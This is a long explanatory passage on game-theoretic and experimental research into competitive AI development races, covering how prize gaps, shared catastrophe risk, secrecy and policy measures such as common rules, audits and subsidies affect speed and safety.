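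A team that knows only its own capability takes more risk the weaker it is, to compensate. The table shows the chance of disaster when μ is 2, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
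| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More information or more teams can sometimes make disaster less likely. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78 per cent if each team knows only its own capability and 67 per cent if every team's capability is public. When capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, adding teams can also reduce the danger. At a μ of 5 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 per cent to about 1 per cent. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. In the model, however, disaster is always least likely when no team knows any team's capability, including its own.

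In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers were close to that condition, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. Companies that release new models every few months give their rivals a much better idea of where they stand.

Armstrong and colleagues' result suggests that secrecy could make a race safer, whereas Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes restraint harder. The results differ because competitors can use information differently in each model. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses a safety level once, so learning that a rival is close can only give it a reason to cut corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can change speed at any time, so a firm that sees its rival's progress can stop when the rival stops and respond when it doesn't. The second model seems closer to how AI companies work, since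 they revise their plans constantly. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that an agreement would need.

Their model also leaves out several things that could make a real race safer or more dangerous. The teams cannot make agreements, learn from small accidents or do research that makes a given speed less risky. Safety only puts a team at a disadvantage, though real customers might prefer a safer product. The model leaves out everyone outside the race. It assumes that every team enters and stays to the end, so it cannot show whether a larger prize would attract more teams. Its percentages illustrate the direction of each effect and are not forecasts. Calibrated models such as *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) are meant to estimate how much of the hurry comes from the contest itself.

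### The dispute over which game describes AI

Trust can prevent a race if AI developers are in a stag hunt, but not if they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Most of the debate over which game applies concerns countries, usually the United States and China, rather than companies.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum first set out the case for racing. Its supporters believe that AGI is feasible soon and that other countries are, or soon will be, trying to build it. They also believe that whoever controls it first will gain a "decisive strategic advantage", enough power to dominate the world, and that a country's security depends on who gets that advantage. On these assumptions, a country does best by racing alone and worst by holding back alone, which makes the contest a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then revise the payoffs in three steps. Only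 the order of the numbers within each row is meant to matter.

| Step in the argument | Neither races | Racing alone | Holding back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| A race is more dangerous than its supporters think | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Winning may not bring a decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Cooperation brings benefits of its own | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

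AI could escape control, but a race could also end in catastrophe in other ways, such as misuse by whoever controls the AI, or a war started by a rival to avoid falling behind. Solving alignment would not by itself prevent these. A race also leaves less time for safety research. If it doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next one replaces it. Tests that reveal a dangerous system are also of little use if a country feels unable to stop.

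These arguments make a race look worse for both sides, but they do not make it less likely. In the second row of the table, a country still gains by racing, whether the other holds back (4 instead of 3) or races too (1 instead of 0). Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could also have lowered the payoff for racing alone, since a single hasty country might lose control of its AI too. That would have directly weakened the temptation to race.

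The temptation to race goes away only if winning is worth less than it seems. One argument that it is worth less is that a decisive advantage may require a very long lead, not just a small one. Such a lead would be hard to keep, because AI companies' security is too weak to stop a determined state from stealing their models. A country about to lose might also sabotage its rival's data centres. If winning is worth less, a country that expects the other to hold back no longer gains by racing. The benefits of cooperation, such as joint safety research and less risk of war, then make mutual restraint the best outcome for each, as in the stag hunt of game theory. These benefits depend on agreements that countries can check and enforce, which nobody has yet shown to be possible for AI.

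Katzke and Futerman (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *The Manhattan Trap*, even though they accept that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. They also accept that states care most about survival. They argue that for these reasons a race would raise the risks of war between great powers, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy, so a state that wanted to survive should prefer cooperation.

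A 2026 forum post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, reduces the question to two numbers. If neither country builds superintelligence, nothing happens. If only one does, it either wins or loses control of its AI, which is a disaster for both. If both build it, each has an even chance of being first, and the winner runs the same risk. The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt when the chance of disaster exceeds

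1 / (1 + k),

where k is how many times worse disaster is than winning is good. If disaster is 9 times worse, the threshold is 10 per cent, and if it is 99 times worse, the threshold is 1 per cent. Since two heads of AI companies have put the danger at 10 per cent or more, the post concludes that an agreement should be possible by their own lights.

In this model, the threshold also determines why a country would build superintelligence. Below it, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would build even if it were certain that nobody else would, because the gamble looks worthwhile in itself. Above it, they face a stag hunt, in which each would rather not take the gamble and would build only out of fear that the other was going to.

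Roussel and colleagues' formulas give different thresholds because they compare racing with a temporary pause, after which one side still wins. They assume a 15 per cent chance that a racing winner causes a disaster. Suppose two evenly matched states compete for a winner-take-all prize, with little uncertainty about the technology. If disaster would be less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good, racing is the only stable outcome. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, the states are in a stag hunt. Above 8.9 times, each pauses even if the other races. With twice as much uncertainty, a burst of speed is less likely to decide the contest, and the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) also finds that adding risks such as misuse and misalignment to a game between states could create conditions for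 cooperation.

Restraint is also harder to sustain when competitors think AGI is close. In a second version of their model, Abraham and colleagues let countries earn money from ordinary AI products until AGI arrives. Suppose that speeding up alone would bring a country a net gain of 10 on the day AGI arrived. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, mutual care is stable as long as careful development earns at least 1.1 more per round than haste would. If the chance is 50 per cent, the required advantage rises to 10 per round. Restraint is harder still if hasty developers earn more before AGI arrives by releasing their products sooner, as they well might.

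No model can settle the dispute, because the answer depends on three things people disagree about: how likely disaster is, how bad it would be and how much the winner would gain. Two countries could even be playing different games, if one feared disaster and the other did not. But the models do show that calling the race a prisoner's dilemma is a claim about those quantities, since two rivals and a large prize are not enough to make it one.

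### The case for keeping a lead

Supporters of racing can accept much of this and still want to race, because they see little reason to trust the other side. The writer Hunter Ash, whom *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes, contrasts AGI with nuclear weapons. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them, and can retaliate if attacked. But if the first AGI system decides everything, as this argument assumes, then building it is the same as using it. A country that kept its promise not to build AGI would have no way to retaliate against a rival that secretly broke the same promise.

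The post replies that the fear of losing can never turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. That is true in its model, but the more a country fears losing, the more confident it must be that its rival will pause. Suppose disaster has a 20 per cent chance of happening and is nine times as bad as winning is good. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a country should pause as long as it thinks its rival is at least 44 per cent likely to do the same. If losing is five times as bad, that threshold rises to 71 per cent. An agreement that a rival could break in secret may not give a country that much confidence.

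Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the most developed version of the argument in 2024. He expected any treaty to be unstable, because each side would be tempted to break out of it and reach superintelligence first. He thought the United States should therefore build a long lead, part of which it could give up later to do more work on safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes him as writing that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". With such a lead, the United States could also oversee an international safety regime.

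Armstrong and colleagues' model gives some support to the case for a wide lead. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety level rises with its lead, and a leader far enough ahead can be completely safe and still win. The race is most dangerous when the competitors are equally capable. Someone who thinks China will race regardless could reasonably conclude that a wide American lead is safer than a narrow one.

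The two-firm example shows how strong the argument becomes if the rival is certain to race. If the firms are replaced by countries, a country that holds back has a 10 per cent chance of winning and faces a 10 per cent risk of disaster. A country that races has a 50 per cent chance of winning and faces a 15 per cent risk. It should then race if defeat is more than about 13 per cent as bad as disaster, when both are compared with a safe victory. Many people would say that domination by a hostile dictatorship is at least that bad. However, this threshold depends on the second racer adding only 5 percentage points to the risk. If two racers created a 40 per cent risk, defeat would have to be 59 per cent as bad as disaster to justify racing.

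Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no rival is certain to race, and that a country that starts racing makes its rival more likely to do so. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival were certain to race. An existing lead may be worth protecting, but trying to extend it gives the other side a reason to hurry and may leave the gap no wider.

Rendall and colleagues add that Aschenbrenner's plan depends on several things going right. China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without starting a war to prevent it. The United States would then have to persuade or force China to accept its safety regime. It would also have to use its lead to work on safety instead of trying to extend it. They think the Trump administration has shown little interest in doing that. An American monopoly on superintelligence could also help a dictator at home.

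Much also depends on what China is doing. Rendall and colleagues see no clear sign in its public behaviour that it is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They also point out that the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on exporting advanced chips to China, which a country in an all-out race would be unlikely to do. However, Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive announced a plan for superintelligence backed by more than 53 billion dollars. The plan makes it harder to be sure that China would not move ahead during an American pause, though it doesn't prove what the Chinese government intends.

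### Security and wealth

Countries that race for security have a different goal from companies that race for profit. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that there is no such thing as a race for gross domestic product, because no level of national income ends the contest. A country whose rival grows faster may still be getting richer and can catch up later. If AGI merely made its owner wealthier, coming second would be disappointing but bearable. In Abraham and colleagues' terms, B would be close to A, because the second country would soon use the technology too.

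A country that fears conquest may not feel safer as it grows, because its safety depends on how it compares with its rival. It may then see defeat as being as bad as disaster, which corresponds to an enmity of 1 in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Rendall and colleagues cite a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might think this way. Some people said "Better dead than Red" during the Cold War, and officials in an AI race might likewise accept a 10 per cent or greater risk of losing control to avoid falling behind.

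The two motives call for different remedies. Companies competing for money can narrow the prize gap by merging, sharing their discoveries or dividing the profits, if competition law allows it. An investor with equal stakes in two rival companies has no reason to care which one wins. Governments competing for military security cannot share ownership in this way. To feel safe without racing, a government would need a way to check that its rival was also holding back, and some protection in case it was not.

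The motives are also easy to confuse, since a company can cite national security to support a policy that would increase its profits. Rendall and colleagues note that much of the lobbying about a Chinese threat comes from the technology industry. They compare it with past cases in which groups that had an interest in confrontation, and better information than the public, exaggerated foreign dangers. The people giving such warnings may believe them, but a government that acts on an exaggerated warning may give its rival a real reason to start racing.

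## How much a race adds to speed and danger

Measuring what rivalry adds requires comparing a race with what the same firms would do under a common rule, as the economist Li Gan does in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In Gan's main example, three racing firms pass through the most dangerous stage of AI development in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common rule would lengthen that stage to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to about 6 per cent.

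Gan calls this stage the takeoff period. It begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. As in Gan's model of a lone developer, each firm divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. A firm going at full speed gives them 45, 50 and 5 per cent respectively. The safety share stays at 5 per cent, so each firm makes only one decision for the whole period, which is how much computing power to move from customers to capability research.

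Computing power doubles every six months whatever the firms choose, and as the AI improves, research becomes ten times as productive. Progress therefore starts slowly and speeds up. At full speed, the firms take about 15 months to get halfway and another 3 to finish. A firm that halves its research share finishes only four months later, because it has more computing power when it reaches each later stage.

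Running a capable model is dangerous for every month it is in use. Training a stronger one adds to the danger, because nobody yet knows how it will behave. Safety knowledge reduces both dangers, so the hazard in any month is

(h + k × speed) × e^(−S),

where h is the danger of running the current model, k is the danger of each further step in capability and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Both h and k rise as the AI becomes more capable. A year of safety research at the 5 per cent share reduces the hazard at every later stage to about 36 per cent of what it would have been. Slowing down gives researchers more time to learn before each stage, but it also prolongs the danger at each stage. With Gan's numbers, the extra learning matters more, since three-quarters of the danger at full speed comes in the last three months.

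### What a firm gains by arriving a month earlier

A catastrophe at any of the three firms ruins them all. Otherwise, each firm keeps a business worth, say, 100, and one also wins a prize of 300. Reaching the technology first helps a firm win the prize but does not guarantee it. Each month of head start multiplies a firm's odds against a rival by about 1.08, so a firm that arrives a year before two rivals who tie with each other wins 55 per cent of the time, compared with a third if all three arrive together.

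Suppose one of three competing firms could arrive a month earlier. Getting its profits sooner would be worth 0.25 per cent of its expected payoff, and better odds of winning would be worth another 2.5 per cent, for a total of 2.75 per cent. The firm weighs this gain against the danger it would add. By speeding up alone, it would add a third of the hazard that all three would add together. It cares about its own loss but not about the equal losses of its two rivals. It therefore speeds up unless all three speeding up by a month would add more than 3 × 2.75, or about 8.3, percentage points to the cumulative hazard, which is the sum of the monthly hazards.

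In general, a racing firm accepts a month of delay only if the same delay by everyone would cut the cumulative hazard by at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π.

Here N is the number of firms, r is the monthly discount rate, κ (kappa) is the strength of the contest and π is the prize's share of everything the firms stand to gain. With N = 3, r = 0.25 per cent, κ = 7.5 per cent and π = 1/2, this comes to 0.75 + 7.5 = 8.25 per cent. Under a common rule, nobody gains a head start and the firms take all their losses into account, so they accept a month of delay if it cuts the hazard by just 0.25 per cent.

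Multiplying every reward by ten would again change nothing, because π, the prize's share of the total, would stay the same. Reducing that share would slow the racing firms down. If π fell from a half to a quarter, they would put 8 per cent of their computing power into research instead of 50 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 49 per cent.

### Separating the contest from the shared hazard

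The table shows what happens if the firms race, if one cause of the race disappears, or if they follow a common rule. The 37-month figure in the second row comes from applying Gan's formula for arrival dates, and the other figures are Gan's own.

| What the firms do | Computing power for capability research | Length of the takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
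| Compete for the prize, but count the harm their haste does to rivals | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Ignore harm to rivals, but win the prize by lottery | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Follow the best common rule that adds at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Follow the best common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Computing power doubles more than 11 times in 69 months, so by the end a research share of only 0.06 per cent is more than three times as much computing power as the firms' 50 per cent was at the start. The firms are mostly waiting for their computing power to grow while safety research continues, rather than halting research. The rule maximises their joint profits and ignores harm to everyone else, so even selfish firms would want to go this slowly if they could bind one another to it.

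The contest's share of the 69-point difference between the race and the common rule depends on which cause one removes first. If a lottery decided who won the prize, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 12 per cent, so the contest would account for 91 per cent of the difference. If the firms first took account of the harm to their rivals, the chance would fall to 33 per cent. Ending the contest would then remove the remaining 27 points, or 39 per cent of the difference. The two shares average 65 per cent.

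The answers differ because the two causes multiply each other's effects. A firm that ignores two-thirds of the losses behaves as if every gain from speed were three times as large, including the gain from better odds of winning. When Gan lowers the chance of catastrophe at full speed to 25 per cent, the contest accounts for 69 or 20 per cent of the difference, depending on which cause is counted first, and 44 per cent on average.

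### More firms, or one that holds back

In Gan's main example, each firm goes faster when it has more rivals. Two firms would put 11 per cent of their computing power into research, with a 53 per cent chance of catastrophe. Four would put in 95 per cent, leaving nothing for customers, with an 81 per cent chance of catastrophe. The increase comes only from the firms' incentives, because Gan divides the same total hazard among them regardless of their number. If each new firm added its own hazard instead, firms might do less research as their number grew beyond three, but the total risk would still rise in every case Gan tried, from one firm to five.

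Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that splitting an industry among more firms makes it faster and more dangerous. In Gan's model, every new firm has its own computing power, whereas in theirs, firms share a fixed pool of resources, which they then shift from safety to speed. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can make AGI safer when there are few firms. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, Wioletta Dziuda favours limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. She also explains that firms might race to build AGI even if they expect it to do more harm than good, because a firm that dropped out would still suffer any catastrophe its rivals caused and so may as well try to win.

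The third economist, Mattias Polborn, had earlier reached a different result about the number of competitors. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models players who increase an unsafe activity without knowing the level at which it threatens them all. In the model, two competitors are enough to create the danger, and additional ones make the players less reckless. Theory alone therefore does not show that an industry of three AI companies would be safer than one of six.

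In Gan's model, restraint by one firm achieves much less than a common rule. If one of the three firms cuts its research to 0.06 per cent, the others slow down only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent. That is 27 per cent of the improvement that a rule binding all three would bring. If one firm makes only a small cut, its rivals slow down if the prize is more than N × (N − 2) times the value of each firm's business, where N is the number of firms, and speed up if it is less. For three firms the threshold is 3, which is exactly the ratio Gan assumes, so the rivals do not react to a small cut. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors are more hopeful. UChicago Harris reports that they expect competitors to slow down if one company can convincingly commit to caution.

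### Publishing, auditing and subsidising

Gan finds that the firms would slow to the pace of the common rule on their own if they all published every capability finding immediately. No firm could then get ahead, so going faster would not improve its odds of winning the prize. Each firm's research would also bring the technology sooner for all three and put all three in greater danger, so each firm would weigh the earlier arrival against the danger just as the whole industry would.

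This works only if firms publish everything immediately. A firm that published late would keep a head start, and one that kept some of its research private would have a reason to speed up again. Foreign rivals, which Gan leaves out, would also get the findings and might not slow down.

In a September 2026 accord with the White House, leading AI companies accepted safety controls and audits, but no limit on speed. Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each firm still gains as much as before by speeding up. Audits might, however, lead firms to do more safety work. If every firm raised its safety share from 5 to 25 per cent, racing firms would also raise their research share from 50 to 75 per cent, leaving nothing for customers. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 per cent, or to 4.1 per cent if the same safety share were combined with a common rule.

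The audits could still be worth having. A fall to 54 per cent is about three-quarters of the improvement from a common rule that adds at most a year. Gan may also exaggerate how much firms would speed up in response, because firms in the model earn nothing from serving customers, while real companies need that revenue to pay for computing power. Better safety research has a similar drawback in the model. If each month of research produced 25 per cent more knowledge, the risk would fall to 63 per cent at the old speed, but the firms would speed up and bring it back to 66 per cent.

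A government could also try to change what computing power costs. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model firms that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. A higher price makes them spend less on both. This makes the race safer only if extra performance makes safety much harder to achieve. Safety in their model is proportional to

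X^α × p^(−θ),

where X is the computing power spent on safety and p is the AI's performance. Performance is proportional to the computing power spent on it, raised to the power β. For identical firms, a higher price increases safety only if θ is greater than α/β. If α and β are equal, doubling performance must more than halve the safety that a given amount of computing power can buy.

A modest subsidy to one firm can make the race more dangerous, because the firm may improve performance faster than safety or its rivals may cut corners. If the subsidy is very large, the rivals can no longer compete, so the favoured firm can concentrate on safety and the risk falls towards zero. Jensen and colleagues warn that this last result would not strictly hold for a firm that also valued better AI for its own sake, since it might keep pushing for performance after beating its rivals. They checked their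 results by computer for many sets of numbers but did not prove them in general.

### How much of the answer Gan assumed

Gan's estimate of how strongly the prize drives AI companies rests on assumptions, not measurements. The 18 months, the 75 per cent and the number of firms come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan then assumes that racing firms put half their computing power into research, and sets the contest at the strength that makes them choose to do so. At that speed, a month of delay would cut the cumulative hazard by 8.3 per cent. Impatience and disregard for rivals can explain why firms would turn down a cut of up to 0.75 per cent. In the model, only the contest can explain the rest, so its large share partly follows from the model's assumptions.

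If companies hurry for some other reason, this method will wrongly count their haste as an effect of the race. By Gan's formula, firms that were not racing would still put half their computing power into research if they discounted future profits by 33 per cent a year, instead of the 3 per cent Gan assumes. They would also do so if they believed the chance of catastrophe at full speed was about 12 per cent, even if it was really 75. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5 to 10 per cent, although the survey question was not about a full-speed takeoff. The model therefore shows how fast a race could make firms go, but not whether a race, impatience or an underestimate of the risk is the reason real companies hurry.

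The fit fails if the actual chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 per cent. Firms would then put more than half their computing power into research even without a contest, so no contest could explain why they stopped at half. The fit also fails if the takeoff at full speed is shorter than about 13 months. Gan keeps the total danger the same in a shorter takeoff, so each month at a given stage is more dangerous and firms have more reason to hurry through it. No contest would then make them settle on 50 per cent. If Gan instead keeps the contest at its original strength, firms still race in a 9- or 12-month takeoff, at the 95 per cent limit.

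The results depend less on the length of the takeoff than on whether safety research is useful. If a takeoff at full speed takes 36 months, the common rule extends it to 84 months and reduces the risk to 4 per cent. If safety research taught the firms nothing, delay would only prolong the danger, and the firms would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule.

### Firms that can change speed

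Firms in Gan's model choose their research share once, so they cannot slow down when a rival does. Fudenberg and Koh's model lets them, and they race when the danger is low, pace when it is high, and may do either in between. The boundaries between these cases depend on g, the rate at which the safety threshold rises, as a fraction of a firm's top speed; α, the rate at which profit grows with a firm's own capability; and β, the rate at which profit shrinks with its rival's capability.

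The danger counts as low when the hazard from racing is below (1 − g) × (α − β), which is how much faster profits grow if both firms race instead of keeping to the safe pace. It counts as high when the hazard is above (1 − g) × α, the growth a leader gives up by keeping to the safe pace while its rival races. When the danger is high, the leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival does not.

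In one example, the two figures are 0.5 and 1, and the hazard is 0.9. A leader facing a rival that always races can expect 0.345 by racing and 0.340 by keeping to the safe pace until the rival catches up. This small difference is enough to keep the race going. If the firms were level and both kept to the safe pace, each could expect 0.4.

In Gan's model, firms can race despite a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe partly because the race has a finish, after which the danger is over, so they can hope to get through the danger quickly. Fudenberg and Koh's model has no finish, and firms that keep racing move further and further beyond what is safe. Which model is closer to reality depends on whether the most capable AI would help to control its successors, as Gan assumes it might, or would only be the start of a more dangerous period.

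### Does knowing more about rivals calm a race?

Armstrong and colleagues' finding that public knowledge of capabilities can make a race more dangerous depends on their assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to the same model. With two states, the first wins with probability

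e^(m × k₁) / (e^(m × k₁) + e^(m × k₂)),

where k₁ and k₂ are the states' performance and m measures how decisive a small lead is. When m is zero, the outcome is a coin toss. As m grows, the better performer becomes almost certain to win.

States compete less when they learn that they are far apart in capability, but take more risks when they learn that they are close. In the main example, the first effect is stronger until m reaches about 6, where a state that is level with its rival can raise its chance of winning from 50 to about 65 per cent by giving up a tenth of full safety. If the same sacrifice would raise the chance by more than that, it is safer for each state to know only its own capability.

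Emery-Xu and colleagues find both effects in the Cold War. In the late 1950s, the Soviet Union boasted about its long-range missiles, and the US Air Force privately believed that America was far behind. When the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate information might have calmed that contest. But in 1957 the Soviet Union showed the world that it was slightly ahead by putting the satellite Sputnik into orbit, and the United States began to hurry.

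A firm deciding whether to stop also needs to know whether its rival would notice and stop too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each advance their technology until they stop for good. If each firm immediately sees the other stop, neither goes past the point where a firm would stop even if its rival's technology stood still. If they find out too slowly, both may keep racing until disaster strikes.

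Detecting sooner that a rival has stopped can also make matters worse, up to a point. In one version of the model, each firm would prefer to stop if the other did, but suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. If trust is low, rational firms race until disaster. If trust is moderate, they may stop immediately, but with faster detection each may be tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped. Stopping becomes stable again only when detection is fast enough.

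In Fudenberg and Koh's model of firms that can slow down and speed up again, learning about rivals' progress sooner never makes pacing harder to sustain. A firm that hides its progress for a time L gains a lead of L × (1 − g), and at moderate levels of danger, firms can sustain pacing only if L is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators with access to unreleased models, such as the research organisation METR, could shorten the time that progress stays hidden.

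AI companies can judge from public releases how close their rivals are, which may encourage them to hurry. But they often keep unreleased models private, which makes it much harder to tell whether a rival has slowed down.

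## Experiments with people in races and contests

The firms in these models work out which choice pays best and make it. Real people may copy one another, misjudge the odds or hate to lose. Experiments can show how people behave when a rival is close, though the prizes are usually only a few pounds.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* describes the experiment closest to an AI race. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited people online, matched them in pairs and asked each person to play a company competing for "technological supremacy". In every round, players chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Both players then saw each other's choice. From the fifth round on, every round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, so the players didn't know how long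 the race would be.

The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each. Players also earned a little each round. If both chose to be safe, they earned 1 unit each, and if both chose to be unsafe, they earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. Only a winner or joint winner who had been unsafe could suffer a setback, which meant losing everything earned in the race. The risk was the share of rounds in which the player had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. In the 60 per cent group, a winner who had been unsafe half the time faced a 30 per cent risk.

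The table shows what a player could expect, in units, if both players stuck to one choice throughout.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe player against a safe one | Safe player against an unsafe one | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

At a maximum of 10 per cent, being unsafe is better whatever the rival does. At 60 or 90 per cent, the two plans form a stag hunt, because a player does best by matching the rival. But players could also mix safe and unsafe rounds. Against a rival who is always safe, a single unsafe round wins the race by half a step. In a nine-round race with a 90 per cent maximum, that round carries a risk of only 10 per cent and raises the player's expected earnings from 59 to about 99.

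### What made players unsafe

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions in advance. They expected players to choose more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and they expected a player's general attitude to risk to help predict unsafe choices. To measure this attitude, they first asked each player to pick one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70.

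Neither prediction held. In the main analysis of 338 people, players acted unsafely about 56 per cent of the time at both levels of risk, and their choice of gamble did not predict how they raced. At the higher level, a winner who acted unsafely at that rate had about an even chance of losing everything.

In the 10 per cent group, players were unsafe 64 per cent of the time. Fernández Domingos and Han added this group after seeing how the first players behaved. South Africans made up 69 per cent of it, compared with 23 per cent of the 60 per cent group, so the difference in behaviour between the groups may partly reflect who took part. Once the analysis allowed for nationality and other characteristics, the effect of the risk level was too small to distinguish from chance.

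Fernández Domingos and Han then searched the 2,888 choices that players made after the first round for other patterns. They had not predicted these patterns, so the findings are more tentative than confirmed predictions would be. The clearest was that players were more likely to choose unsafely after their rival had done so. In an analysis that accounts for each player's position, previous choice and first move, a rival's unsafe choice multiplies the odds of an unsafe choice by about 2.3 (a coefficient of 0.83). That would raise a player's chance of being unsafe from 50 per cent to about 70 per cent.

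Part of this effect may come from differences between pairs, since two players who were both inclined to be unsafe would appear to follow each other. In a second analysis that allows for such differences, the coefficient for a player who had just been safe falls from about 0.6 to 0.28, just short of statistical significance.

Players who were unsafe in the first round were more likely to be unsafe later. The coefficient is 0.29, enough to raise a 50 per cent chance to 57 per cent, but it shrinks to about 0.2 when the analysis includes the rival's behaviour and the state of the race. An early unsafe move might commit a player to a reckless style, or it might only reveal a style the player already had.

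The evidence that people take more risks when they fall behind is weaker than the experiment's title suggests. When both players had just made safe choices, each step ahead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice (coefficient −0.30), and each step behind increased them by about a third. This result is only just statistically significant, and is not significant if the analysis leaves out first moves. By contrast, players who had just made an unsafe choice were estimated to be slightly more likely to make another if they were ahead. Averaged over all situations, being ahead or behind made no clear difference.

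To explain how such behaviour might persist, Fernández Domingos and Han built a model in which players imitate others who earn more. Players can always act safely, always act unsafely, or copy the rival's previous move after starting either safe or unsafe. When imitation is strong, the always-unsafe strategy takes over if the maximum risk is below about 20 per cent. Between 20 and 60 per cent, the copier that starts unsafe does best, and above 60 per cent the copier that starts safe does. A player who starts safe against an unsafe rival stays half a step behind for the whole race, never wins and so never risks a setback.

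In that version of the model, unsafe play almost disappears at a maximum risk of 90 per cent, but the real participants played unsafely more than half the time. The model fits their behaviour best when its simulated players barely imitate success and sometimes change strategy at random. The model shows that copying can keep a race going, but it leaves much of what the participants did unexplained.

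The experiment also left out the shared hazard, because reckless players risked only their own earnings. The results show how people respond to a rival's moves once a race has begun. Because every player had a rival and the prize was always 100 units, the experiment could not test whether the same people would have been more careful alone or more reckless for a larger prize.

### When only the winner is paid

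A Norwegian experiment changed how it divided rewards while keeping the average payment about the same. Eriksen and Kvaløy (2012), in *Myopic risk-taking in tournaments*, gave 280 students 100 units in each of nine rounds and let them stake any portion on a lottery. A student had a one-in-three chance of winning two and a half times the stake and otherwise lost it. On average, a stake of 60 units gained 10.

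Some students kept what they earned. Others competed in groups of three. The student with the most units after nine rounds received 600 kroner, and all three received 50 kroner for taking part, so the average payment in these groups was 250 kroner, or about 45 dollars at the time. Some students could change their stake and see the results after every round, while others had to fix their stake for three rounds at a time.

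| How often students chose and saw results | Average stake when each student kept the earnings | Average stake when only the winner got the prize |
|---|---|---|
| Every round | 49.2 | 59.9 |
| Every three rounds | 59.1 | 54.7 |

In an experiment by Eriksen and Kvaløy, students competing for a single prize took more risk than students who kept their own earnings, but only if they saw the results of every round. When they saw results less often, the competitors staked slightly less than the other students. Earlier experiments had found that people paid individually take less risk when they check their results often, because they feel each loss. The students without rivals behaved the same way, but the competitors took more risk when they saw results often. Eriksen and Kvaløy suggest that competitors may dislike trailing, and that staking heavily for three rounds at once could leave them too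 far behind.

Being ahead or behind had a clearer effect here than in the AI race experiment. Among competitors who saw the results every round, leaders staked an average of 47 units, while the students behind them staked 68. Someone in second place gets nothing extra for finishing close to the winner, so a gamble that will probably fail can still be worth taking. AI companies that compare their models every few months are more like the students who saw frequent results, although a company that comes second can still be profitable.

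The comparison cannot separate the effect of having rivals from the effect of a wide prize gap, because the students who kept their earnings had neither. A better test for AI would have kept the groups of three and varied how much the second and third students received.

A leader can sometimes do better by taking a risk than by playing safe. Suppose two players can each take a gamble that adds or subtracts 20 points with equal probability. A leader who is 30 points ahead is certain to win by declining it. If the lead is only 10 points and the follower gambles, a leader who declines will lose half the time. A leader who also gambles will lose only a quarter of the time if the two outcomes are independent, and never if they are always the same. Nieken and Sliwka (2010), in *Risk-taking tournaments*, tested a two-person contest of this kind in the laboratory. They concluded that risk-taking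 depends heavily on the size of the lead and on how closely the two players' outcomes are correlated, and that most participants behaved roughly as theory predicts.

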